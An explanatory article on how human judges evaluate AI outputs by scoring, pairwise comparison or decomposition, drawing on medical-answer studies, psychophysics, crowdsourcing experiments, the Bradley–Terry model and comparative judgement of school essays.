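# Comparing, scoring and decomposing: how people judge AI outputs

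## What a judge of AI outputs can be asked to do

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what an AI system has produced, such as an answer, a translation or a summary. Developers rely on it wherever no program can check the output. A judge can grade one answer, choose between two, or break an answer into parts and judge the parts. Many researchers consider choosing the easiest and most dependable of these, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, gives this as the main advantage of training on comparisons.

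Developers use judges' verdicts to train models. They collect many choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, a second model that predicts human verdicts and whose predictions guide the training of the first. Verdicts are also used to rank finished models. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) lists Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, among the leaderboards based on pairwise choices. The hardest use is catching errors in work the judge could not have produced, as when a patient reads medical advice. Such a judge may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, a danger that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for preference data in general. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, and factored evaluation, in which many judges each settle a small piece of a comparison,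 are meant to help judges in this position.

### One question, two answers

A user of K Health, an online medical service, asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she became pregnant. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes her question with a physician's answer and two answers by language models, one of them Meta's Llama 3.1. The physician's answer and Llama's both explain that the drug is not an antibiotic, that it can cause severe birth defects, and that patients need pregnancy tests and two forms of birth control. The physician's answer adds that the drug can kill the fetus, while Llama's adds that a woman who becomes pregnant should stop taking it immediately and tell her doctor.

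In scoring, or direct judgement, the judge sees A alone and gives it a grade or number that doesn't depend on B. Bologna and colleagues hired six physicians to state on a five-point scale, from "disagree" to "agree", whether an answer was correct, whether it addressed the question and whether it communicated the risks. To score this way, a judge must have a standard in mind, such as how much an answer about Accutane must contain to move from "partially agree" to "agree". The judge must also apply the same standard to every answer, and each of these physicians had 150 to score.

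In comparative judgement, the judge sees two outputs, A and B, together and says which is better. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 such choices by more than 736 clinicians, who did not know which model had written which answer. A clinician comparing two answers doesn't need a fixed standard, but has to weigh, for example, B's instruction to stop the drug against A's mention of fetal death. Only "A" or "B" is recorded, not the reason or the preference strength, meaning how much better the winner was.

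Decomposition splits either the answer or the question of how good it is into parts that judges assess separately. For half of their work, the physicians in *CQA-Eval* judged one highlighted sentence at a time in the context of the answer, for up to six sentences per answer. Elhassan and colleagues instead gave clinicians a rubric, a list of criteria, to score each answer from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and several other qualities. Both methods let a reader see which part of the answer or which quality was judged poor.

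Somebody must then choose a rule for turning the row into a verdict on the whole answer. Under one rule that Bologna and colleagues used, a single incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect, while a single relevant sentence made it relevant. A long answer therefore has more chances to be judged incorrect and more chances to be judged relevant. Judging each sentence can also miss omissions. If A had left out birth defects, every remaining sentence could still have been true, and there would have been no sentence to highlight.

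A judge can combine decomposition with either of the other methods by scoring the parts or comparing them. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, raters first chose between two recordings. After the software locked that choice, they compared the same recordings again on six separate aspects.

### What "easier" can mean

The claim that comparing is easier can mean that comparing takes the judge less effort, that judges agree more, that more of their verdicts are correct, or that each minute of judging yields more information. Any of these can be true without the others.

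*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert and Kucherenko, 2021) compared the effort of rating and choosing with 100 online participants, who judged how human-like the gestures of animated speakers looked. Each participant went through ten pairs of clips twice, once rating every clip from 1 to 5 and once picking the better clip of the pair or calling the two equal. A page took about 31 seconds with ratings and 25 with a choice. Part of the difference may come from the software, which let participants play both clips at once only when they were choosing. 56% of participants preferred choosing, too few to distinguish from an even split. Decomposing an answer takes more effort than scoring it whole. The physicians in *CQA-Eval* spent an average of 239 seconds scoring a whole answer and 460 scoring its sentences, and they found the sentence work harder, though less frustrating.

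In the gesture study, participants agreed more when they chose between outputs than when they rated them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the average of twelve participants was 0.77 for choices and 0.62 for ratings. For a single participant drawn at random, the figures were only 0.23 and 0.14 on a version of kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by luck, so one person's choice was still mostly noise.

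Physicians who compare answers do not always agree either. In *MedSonor* (2026), a test of medical language models that take in clinical audio, six physicians judged the same 18 pairs, and any two of them gave the same verdict 59.6% of the time. They had three options, including a tie. If each is equally likely, chance agreement is about 33% and kappa is about 0.39. Bologna and colleagues, who calculated kappa in the same way, found 0.74 when physicians scored whole answers for correctness. The materials differ too much for these figures to rank the methods, but the figures do show that presenting answers in pairs does not guarantee agreement. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, all three raters likewise agreed on the direction of preference in only 31 of 81 comparisons.

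Scoring may even yield more information per minute than comparing. A choice among "left", "right" and "equal" can carry at most 1.58 bits, and two ratings on a five-point scale at most 4.64. At the speeds of the gesture study, comparing can yield at most about 4 bits a minute and rating about 9. Single raters agreed so little that much of rating's extra information is noise, so the real difference could be small or could favour comparing. The number of items also matters, because ten answers need ten scores but form 45 possible pairs. Wolfert and Kucherenko recommend ratings for studies that test more than three systems. Decomposing takes less work if judges check only some of the sentences in each answer. Bologna and colleagues found that verdicts on three sentences per answer took half the work of verdicts on six and correlated with them above 0.8.

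None of these figures shows whether the verdicts were correct. Verdicts on medical advice can be checked against a correct answer, at least in principle, but gestures have no correct answer.

### Agreeing and being wrong

Reliability is how much judges agree with each other, or with themselves when they judge the same output again. Validity is how well their verdicts track what they are meant to measure, such as correctness. Researchers can estimate reliability just by collecting more verdicts. Bologna and colleagues had their physicians judge six answers a second time, and the physicians repeated their verdict on the whole answer 97% of the time for correctness but only 47% of the time for communicating risks. Bologna and colleagues note that this sample is small.

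Checking whether a judge's verdicts are valid requires an outside standard, and often the only one available is other judges' verdicts. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had physicians mark answers independently and used the majority verdict as the reference label. This is reasonable, but it makes the majority right by definition.

Judges can agree and still be wrong because they can share a bias. Averaging many verdicts largely cancels out individual lapses of attention, but it doesn't cancel out a shared preference for long, confident answers. In that case, adding judges only makes the wrong result look more certain.

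*CQA-Eval* probably contains a case of judges making the same mistake. The physician-written answers were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. When the judges scored whole answers, they gave the physicians' answers 0.78 out of 1 for correctness and both models' answers more than 0.9. When they scored sentence by sentence, the physicians' answers scored 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suspect that in the whole-answer task the judges mistook length for correctness. If so, the judges shared an error that their agreement of 0.74 did not reveal. Alternatively, some short answers may have deserved a lower score for what they left out, which a sentence-by-sentence check would tend to miss.

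Elhassan and colleagues could test choices more directly, because the same clinician chose between two answers and scored them on the rubric. Across about 5,160 comparisons, clinicians preferred the answer they had scored as less accurate 2.1% of the time, and the one they had scored as less harmless 4.0% of the time. The preferred answer scored no higher than the other much more often, in 39% of comparisons for accuracy and 46% for harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

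The figures support a slightly narrower claim, because nearly all of those cases are ties, and a clinician who finds two answers equally safe has to choose on other grounds. The recorded vote doesn't show whether the clinician chose an answer for its safety or its clarity. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.59 against 0.55 on a measure of fit), although completeness is a matter of substance in medical advice. The rate of outright contradiction may also be too low, since people who choose between two answers and also score them may adjust the scores to match their choice.

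### From choices to a scale

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to turn choices into measurements in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, with handwriting specimens and children's drawings among his examples. He assumed that the same specimen seems slightly better to a person on some occasions and slightly worse on others, and that these impressions form a bell curve around a typical value, S, which is the specimen's place on the scale. Because impressions vary, the weaker of two specimens is sometimes chosen, and this happens more often the closer the two are on the scale.

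Thurstone worked through five versions, of which Case V is the simplest. It assumes that all specimens have the same spread of impressions and that the impression of one does not affect the impression of the other. The difference between two such impressions has a spread √2 times as wide, so

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

where x₁₂ is the point on a standard bell curve that corresponds to the share of judgements in favour of specimen 1. If that share is 75%, x₁₂ is about 0.67 and the gap is about 0.95, in units of the spread of one specimen. Thurstone considered Case V good enough for coarse scaling and warned against assuming equal spreads without a test.

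The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, does nearly the same job with simpler arithmetic. Each answer has a positive strength, a for answer A and b for answer B, and

P(judge chooses A) = a / (a + b)

Most users work with the logarithms of the strengths. Writing d for the gap ln a − ln b, the formula becomes

P(judge chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

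If judges choose A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, so a is three times b and the gap d is ln 3, or about 1.10. The table gives the gap for other percentages, with Thurstone's gap for comparison and the equivalent in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings.

| Share choosing A | Bradley–Terry gap | Thurstone gap, Case V | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 70 |
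| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 | 382 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 | 798 |

The gap between A and B can be measured only if judges are somewhat inconsistent. If every judge chose A every time, the odds would be infinite and the gap could not be estimated as a finite number.

The model also makes a testable prediction. Gaps in strength add up, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats a third answer, C, 75% of the time, A should beat C 90% of the time. Real choices can break this rule. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes intransitivity, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which arises when different qualities decide different comparisons. No set of strengths can reproduce such a cycle. The same paper points out that pairwise choices do not reveal what kinds of judges produced them. A 75% share for A gives a gap of 1.10 whether every clinician wavers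 between the two answers or three quarters always want A and the rest always want B.

A reward model applies the formula to answers that nobody has judged. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it is usually a language model with an altered final stage, which takes in a question and an answer and returns one number. The difference between the numbers for two answers is used as d in the formula. For every recorded choice, training imposes a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gives both answers the same number, 0.29 if it rates the chosen answer 1.10 higher, and 1.39 if it rates the chosen answer 1.10 lower. Reducing these penalties over many thousands of pairs brings the model's ratings closer to human choices. Developers train on choices rather than scores partly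 for reasons that the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out.

### The missing zero

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between two answers' values. If A has the value 2.10 and B has 1.00, the model predicts a 75% share for A, and it predicts the same share if the values are −3.90 and −5.00. Adding the same amount to every answer's value changes no prediction, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies, however many are collected. Thurstone called the origin of his scale arbitrary and let the user place it at any specimen. *Video2World* centres its ratings at an average of 1000 and describes them as relative preference, not as a percentage of tasks completed. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero either, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* advises testing the reward model on choices it has not seen and not reading its raw score as an absolute value.

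The missing zero could be dangerous for the patient with the Accutane question. Two other answers might both assure her that the drug is safe in pregnancy, one clearly written and the other muddled. Judges forced to choose might well pick the clear one 75% of the time. The gap between their scores would then be 1.10, the same as if judges preferred A to B 75% of the time, even though A and B both warn her and neither of these answers does. Wolfert and Kucherenko make the same point more generally, using a "poor" system that easily beats a "very poor" one.

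Some designs recover part of the information about general quality that comparisons lose. The speech raters in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* could answer "both good" or "both bad", which records their view of the general level. But the basic Bradley–Terry formula can't represent that view, and treating both replies as ties discards it. Another design includes an answer of known quality and sets its value to zero. If the physician's answer A were used this way, a positive value would mean that judges prefer an answer over the physician's. Somebody would still have to judge A directly to decide whether it is good enough to give to a patient.

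## Experiments with tones and crowd workers

Psychologists were studying how well people score and compare things long before AI outputs existed. Much of their work uses absolute identification, a task in which a person hears or sees one item at a time and says which one it is. The items differ in only one respect, as with ten tones numbered from lowest to highest pitch. Answering "Tone 7" is a simple direct judgement, and unlike a grade for an answer about Accutane, it is either right or wrong.

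### How many tones a person can name

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, start from a puzzle that the psychologist George Miller described in 1956. Miller reviewed identification experiments and measured in bits how much people's answers revealed about what they had heard or seen. Each extra bit doubles the number of items a person could tell apart without error. Listeners never confused two or three tones, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenters added, the answers carried no more than about 2.5 bits, equivalent to sorting the tones into six classes without error. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness, or about five classes, and 1.9 bits for the saltiness of water, or about four. Averaged over all the attributes in the review, the limit was 2.6 bits, or 6.5 classes.

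Spreading the tones further apart hardly helps people identify them. In one experiment Stewart and colleagues describe, listeners identified tones between 420 and 563 hertz about as well as tones between 363 and 652 hertz. People can distinguish two neighbouring items almost perfectly as a pair, but find them hard to name when they are part of a larger set. By one estimate Stewart and colleagues cite, people's judgements of magnitude vary about a hundred times as much as their judgements of whether two items differ.

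Miller's review also contains early evidence about decomposition. In one experiment the tones differed in six properties, including pitch, loudness and duration, and listeners rated each property separately. Their ratings carried 7.2 bits in total, enough to distinguish about 150 kinds of tone. That is only 1.2 bits per property, slightly more than is needed to tell "high" from "low". Judging several properties therefore gave more information overall, though the rating of each property was less precise. Written answers also differ in many respects at once, so the limit of about six classes doesn't determine how many grades a judge of AI outputs can use.

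### Whether scoring is a kind of comparing

The psychologist Donald Laming proposed in 1984 that people judge a tone by comparing it with the last one, not with a scale in memory. In his account, they hear whether the new tone is much lower, lower, equal, higher or much higher, and work out a number from that. A judgment with five possible outcomes carries at most about 2.3 bits, which is close to the limits in Miller's review.

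Stewart and colleagues developed a fuller mathematical model on the same principle. In most identification experiments, the listener learns the correct number after each tone. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds three steps higher, the listener answers 7. In simplified form,

answer = last correct number + perceived difference in steps + noise

The noise grows with the number of answers that are still possible. In a set of ten tones, a higher tone that follows tone 4 could be any of six, but one that follows tone 6 could be any of only four, so the listener should make fewer mistakes after tone 6.

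The model also accounts for people's tendency in these experiments to answer as if an item were closer to the previous one than it is. Stewart and colleagues suppose that part of the previous difference carries over into the current one. For example, when a listener hears tones 5, 2 and 6, the last difference is +4. If a tenth of the difference before it (−3) carries over, the listener perceives +3.7 and places the last tone at 5.7, slightly too close to tone 2.

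Two findings favour this account. In an experiment by Stewart and colleagues, listeners mistook the direction of the change from one tone to the next in only 1.2% of their answers. In an earlier study, listeners identified eight loudness levels, each played as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the sound switched from one type to the other, the previous sound influenced the answer less, but accuracy fell. If the previous sound only biased an otherwise absolute judgement, weakening its influence should have raised accuracy.

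Brown, Marley and Lacouture raised a serious objection in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007). They pointed out that people are especially accurate after the largest jumps, where the model has the most noise. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this gain in accuracy when he fits it to individual answers, though it underestimates the size. The model fits better if he assumes that listeners sometimes compare a tone with the one before last. He acknowledges that if they could compare it with any earlier tone, his model would become a rival model, in which people match each item against examples in long-term memory.

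People also seem to need long-term memory when the steps between items are unequal. In *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, Stewart and Matthews (2009) accept that people need lasting knowledge of how such a set is laid out, but argue that this doesn't require a direct link from each magnitude to its label. Stewart and colleagues had already cited evidence of lasting memory. When experimenters changed the loudness of a whole set from one day to the next, the previous day's set still biased people's answers.

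*Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent, 2016) is the most direct challenge. In the study, 16 students saw lines of eight lengths, one at a time, and reported how many sizes separated each line from the one before. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The students were right only 35% of the time when the line was the same as the last one, and they did no better than chance on large jumps. Guest and colleagues conclude that people probably identify lines by recalling examples. They also admit that people might use a difference without being able to report it, and that their students learned the size of each jump but not the position of each line, which the model requires.

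The students had to report the size of a difference, but a judge comparing two AI answers usually only has to say which is better. Listeners almost never mistook the direction of a difference, so the result of Guest and colleagues is compatible with comparison being easy. It is more a reason to avoid asking judges how much better one answer is.

Whichever theory is right, the experiments show that a score given in a sequence depends partly on what came just before it. The problem could be worse for people who judge AI outputs, because they rarely learn the correct grade after each answer. Stewart and colleagues assume that without such feedback people rely on their own last response. If so, a mistake in one score could carry over to the next.

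### Leniency and random error

In an identification experiment each person names every tone, but developers often divide AI answers among many judges. Some judges are stricter than others, which adds another source of noise. A simple model has three parts:

score = quality + leniency of the judge + random error

Suppose that answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 points. Leniency varies between judges with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 point, and random error has a standard deviation of 0.5. If one judge scores A and another scores B, the difference between the scores contains two leniencies and two errors. The squares of independent spreads add up, so the difference has a spread of

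√(1² + 1² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = √2.5 ≈ 1.58

The true gap of 0.5 is about 0.32 of this spread. If the spread follows a bell curve, A comes out ahead of B about 62% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

If one judge sees both answers, that judge's leniency raises or lowers both by the same amount and disappears from the difference. Only the errors remain:

√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

The gap is now about 0.71 of the spread, and A scores higher than B about 76% of the time. To reach 76% with separate judges, a developer would need to average scores from five judges for A and five others for B, for a total of ten scores instead of two.

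None of this gain depends on asking for a comparison. A judge who scores both answers orders them correctly 76% of the time, and so does a judge who forms the same two impressions but says only which answer is better. If a study had different people score A and B but the same person compare them, comparison would appear to have an advantage that actually comes from having one person judge both answers. To test the question format itself, researchers must show each judge both answers, whichever format they use. They can also correct for consistently lenient judges afterwards by subtracting each judge's average score, if every judge received a similar mix of answers.

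Comparing can still have advantages over scoring, even when the same person scores both outputs. A judge's leniency may change over an afternoon, so they may judge A and B by different standards. If the judge's leniency at the two moments correlates at 0.8 instead of 1, the share of correct orderings falls from 76% to 70%. A coarse scale also produces ties that a forced choice would break. People might also make smaller errors when they look at two things together, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

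### Seven tasks for crowd workers

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran such an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned them either to give numbers or to choose between two items. For example, workers estimated the distance between two American cities, or said which of two pairs of cities was further apart. They then converted the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive items the same worker had rated higher. Since one worker scored both items, a worker's consistent leniency can't explain any difference in the results.

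| Task | Errors when choosing | Errors when scoring | Time when choosing | Time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
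| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The times are medians for the whole task. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. Choosing produced fewer errors on all seven tasks, with differences from 2 percentage points for taglines to 29 for distances. Workers who typed in distances ordered them barely better than chance. Shah and colleagues infer that people who compare don't first form two scores and then check which is higher.

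Some features of the experiment may exaggerate the difference. Shah and colleagues counted a tie between two scores as half an error, which would matter most in tasks where workers often gave both items the same score. Workers earned 20 cents for either version, so those who spent five minutes on distances earned much less per minute than those who spent a minute and a half, and may have tried less hard. The times also favor choosing less than they seem to. If each item appeared in only one pair, workers who chose gave half as many answers as workers who scored, so a single choice took longer than a single score for taglines, circles and search results.

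### How much noise is too much

Because a choice can carry less information than a score, Shah and colleagues calculated how much less noisy choices must be to make up for it. Suppose that judges give n answers about d items, that a score has noise with standard deviation s, and that a choice has noise with standard deviation c. The calculation concerns the squared error per item that the best method of estimation would make in the worst case. For scoring, that error is

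d × s² / n

For comparing, under Thurstone's Case V, it lies between

0.0008 κ × d × c² / n and (5/κ²) × d × c² / n

The quantity κ is at most a quarter and shrinks as the items spread out relative to the noise. Both errors depend on d and n in the same way, so which method is better depends only on the noise, not on how many answers are collected.

The two limits for comparing are too far apart to give a practical threshold. With κ at its largest, comparing is guaranteed to do better only when a score is about nine times as noisy as a choice, and scoring is guaranteed to do better only when a score is less than a seventieth as noisy as a choice. Almost every real task must fall between these limits. Shah and colleagues advise testing both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

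Suppose a judge makes the same errors under both formats and two answers are nearly equal in quality. A choice between them then gives 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the quality gap that the exact difference between their scores would give. Comparing therefore gives more information than scoring when its noise is below about 80% of the noise in that difference, because 0.8² is 0.64. Scoring has a greater advantage when the answers are further apart. When the gap is twice the noise, a choice gives only 13% of the information, since judges nearly always pick the same winner and their choices show little about how far ahead it is.

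Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of several workers. They repeatedly drew five workers who had scored and five who had chosen, and estimated the true values from each group. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with choices and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with choices and 0.508 with scores, a small difference given how much the results varied between draws. For spelling mistakes, the error was very slightly lower with scores, at 0.350 against 0.358. Choices gave the better ranking in all three tasks. But before measuring the errors, they rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, like the true values. This gave the estimates from choices a zero and a unit, which choices alone can't provide.

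### Generated text and paintings

Judging whether a text is clear usually has no right answer, unlike counting its misspelled words. Belz and Kow's 2010 paper *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* tested both formats on the output of programs that write text. The texts were weather forecasts for oil rigs, short descriptions of furniture and faces, and Wikipedia introductions in which a program had chosen how to refer to people. One group rated single texts for clarity and fluency. Another group saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, going further the more strongly they preferred it.

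Belz and Kow measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges rank the programs identically and 0 when their rankings show no overall agreement.

| Texts | Clarity, rating | Clarity, comparing | Fluency, rating | Fluency, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to people | 0.543 | 0.717 | 0.760 | 0.725 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.497 | 0.626 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| Furniture and faces | 0.471 | 0.573 | 0.676 | 0.654 |

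Judges agreed noticeably more about clarity when they compared outputs, in all three experiments. Comparing made almost no difference to agreement about fluency, slightly lowering it in two of the three. The judges may already have had a usable standard for whether English reads well, but not for how clear a weather forecast should be.

Belz and Kow also found that comparisons usually revealed more statistically significant differences between programs. In two of the experiments, this is partly because they collected 2.5 and 3.5 times as many comparisons as ratings. In the Wikipedia experiment, which had 300 trials in each format, switching from ratings to comparisons raised the number of significant differences from 19 to 26 out of 45 for clarity but lowered it from 27 to 24 for fluency.

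Differences in leniency affected the ratings of the furniture and face descriptions. Raters used a slider without numbers, and their clarity scores depended more on who the judge was than on which program had written the text. When people compared descriptions instead, the judge's effect on clarity was no longer significant. Raters differed just as widely in their fluency scores, but they ranked the programs about as consistently as the people who compared, because ranking the programs within each judge's own scores had already removed most of the leniency.

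Belz and Kow conclude that people can express preference strength consistently. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because each slider position records both which text a judge preferred and by how much. Judges who agreed only on which text was better could still have produced consistent results.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided one weakness of the earlier studies by giving both tasks to the same people. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of Chinese painting, judged 50 paintings of their type on composition, colour and three other qualities. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs, with ties allowed. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

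Each expert gave 250 scores but made 3,060 comparisons to produce the better figure. An expert's ranking of a painting on one quality therefore rested on either a single score or about 24 comparisons. Scoring also forced many ties, because there were 50 paintings and only five possible scores. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when they equalised the number of judgements, which suggests that quantity alone doesn't explain it. Even so, the study measures agreement about beauty, which could reflect the experts' shared taste.

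Zhao and colleagues kept the scores and used paintings on which the experts closely agreed as anchors, fixed points that tie the ranking from the comparisons to the scale from 1 to 5. With anchors, two methods of turning the comparisons into scores differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them. The anchors supply the zero point that comparisons lack, but only as far as the experts agree on what a 1 or a 5 means.

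### Too many pairs

Fifty paintings form 1,225 pairs, and a thousand AI answers would form 499,500, so researchers compare only some of the pairs. Zhao and colleagues used 612 pairs for each type of painting. In a trial with a substitute for the experts' judgements, a ranking from 612 pairs correlated at 0.986 with one from all 1,225.

The choice of which pairs to leave out also matters. Suppose researchers compare 25 of the paintings thoroughly with each other, do the same with the other 25, and link the two groups by a single pair. Any mistake about that pair shifts one whole group relative to the other. Shah and colleagues calculate that the upper limit on the error grows with the cube of the number of items for such a layout, but only with the square if the pairs connect all the items well. A well-connected layout can use few pairs. For example, 150 pairs are enough to link all 50 paintings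 if each is compared with six others.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses ratings first and comparisons later to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, on a limited budget. Most early comparisons would be wasted, because learning which of the two worst candidates is better doesn't help to find the best. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are enough to show roughly which candidates are in contention, and comparisons can then settle the close cases among them. This fits the calculation above, in which choices kept the most information when the answers were close.

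Their algorithm looks for items that it may have wrongly included in or left out of the top few. It then requests the rating or comparison likely to reduce the expected loss from these mistakes most for its cost. A comparison can also change the estimates for items that weren't part of it. If A beat B and C beat D, and B then beats C, the estimate for A rises and the estimate for D falls. In simulations, the algorithm did better than the few existing methods. But simulated judges follow the model that the researchers gave them, so it is unclear how much the algorithm would help with real judges.

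Best–worst scaling reduces the number of questions in another way. A judge sees several items at once, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If a judge shown A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. These two picks settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C. For 50 items, 100 sets of four would show each item eight times and produce 500 pairwise results. Researchers can score an item by subtracting the number of times it was picked as worst from the number of times it was picked as best, then dividing by the number of times it appeared.

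The five results from one set are less valuable than five separate comparisons, because a judge who misreads A and wrongly calls it best makes up to three mistakes at once. The scores still have no fixed zero. Judges must also keep four items in mind, which is easy with single words or short taglines but much harder with long answers about a drug.

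## Marking school essays by comparison

School essays are closer to AI answers than tones or city distances are. They are long, they can be good in one way and poor in another, and there is no answer key to show which of two is better. Examiners in England normally score them against a mark scheme, a rubric that lists what earns marks, and they often disagree. In *Rank ordering versus marking*, a study by Holmes, Black and Morin (2017) for the exam regulator Ofqual, six to eight examiners marked the same answers to three history questions. The correlation between two examiners' rank orders, which is 1 when the orders are identical, averaged only 0.52 to 0.54.

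The assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed in 2004 that examiners should compare school essays instead of marking them. In *Comparative judgement for assessment*, Pollitt (2012) notes that marking is little more than two centuries old and arose largely because universities had more students to examine. He argues that people who use exam results expect them to reflect an overall judgement of the work. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, add that summing many small judgements tends to favour reliability over validity.

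### From choices to scores

*Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers scan the scripts (students' written answers), remove the names and load them into a website. A teacher sees two scripts, reads a short question such as "The better writing?" and clicks on one of the scripts. Several teachers do this many times with different pairs, and a computer fits the Bradley–Terry model to all their choices.

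The computer starts with a rough guess at each script's strength and improves it in rounds:

new strength of a script = its wins ÷ sum over opponents of (number of meetings ÷ combined strength of the two)

Suppose script A beats script B in three of four comparisons and both start with a strength of 1. A's new strength is 3 ÷ (4 ÷ 2) = 1.5 and B's is 1 ÷ (4 ÷ 2) = 0.5, so one calculation gives the expected odds of 3 to 1. With many scripts, the computer repeats the calculation until the strengths stop changing. Beating a strong script raises a script's strength more than beating a weak one, because a strong opponent reduces the sum that its wins are divided by. The scores are the logarithms of the strengths.

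Each score also has a standard error, which shows how precise it is:

standard error = 1 ÷ √(sum of p × (1 − p) over all the script's meetings)

Here p is the model's probability that the script wins. After 20 comparisons with equally good scripts, the standard error is 1 ÷ √(20 × 0.25), or about 0.45. If the script had a 91% chance of winning each comparison, the standard error would be about 0.78. Comparisons between closely matched scripts are therefore more informative, as they were under Thurstone's model in the previous section.

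Jones and Davies suggest collecting ten comparisons for every script, or 1,000 comparisons for 100 scripts. Since every comparison involves two scripts, each script appears 20 times. Researchers use both ways of counting, so their recommendations are easy to misread by a factor of two.

Making ten comparisons is slow, even though each one is quick. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) collects times from two studies. In one, Pollitt timed judges of primary-school writing, though his figure covers only the faster half of the judges. In the other, McMahon and Jones timed teachers who judged reports of a chemistry experiment. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) estimates times for English essays of about 500 words, written for the GCSE exams that students in England take at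 16.

| Work | One comparison | Marking one script | Ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school writing | 3 min 15 s | 15–20 min | 32 min 30 s |
| Chemistry reports | 33 s | 51 s | 5 min 30 s |
| GCSE English essays | 3 min 30 s | 7 min | 35 min |

With ten comparisons per script, comparing takes about 1.5 to 6 times as long as having one examiner mark every script once. It can save time only if its scores are good enough to replace several rounds of marking.

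### How reliable the scores are

Most studies report a figure called scale separation reliability:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) ÷ variance of the scores

If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a typical standard error of 0.6, squaring these gives variances of 4 and 0.36, so the reliability is (4 − 0.36) ÷ 4, or 0.91. Under this formula, any spread the standard errors don't explain counts as real differences between scripts.

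Split-halves reliability is a more direct check. Researchers divide the judges at random into two groups, calculate scores from each group's choices and correlate the two sets of scores. They repeat this with different splits, often 100 times, and take the average or median correlation.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated both figures for 101 sets of comparisons, about three quarters of them from education. The median was 0.91 for scale separation and 0.79 for split halves. Much of the gap arises because each half has only half of the data. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown correction, estimates the reliability of k pooled sets of judgements from the correlation r between two of them:

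pooled reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.79 and k = 2, the formula gives 0.88. Its derivation assumes a test made up of separate questions, but Kinnear and colleagues found that using it brought the two measures closer together.

The number of comparisons matters more than the number of judges. From 49 assessments, Verhavert and colleagues calculated in 2019 that a script needs 10 to 14 appearances for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Because each comparison involves two scripts, this means 5 to 7 comparisons per script for 0.70 and 13 to 19 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues consider ten comparisons per script generally sufficient, but advise researchers to aim for a scale separation reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. In 32 of the 35 cases where they calculated this coefficient from half the judges and got a value above 0.8, the two halves correlated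 above 0.7.

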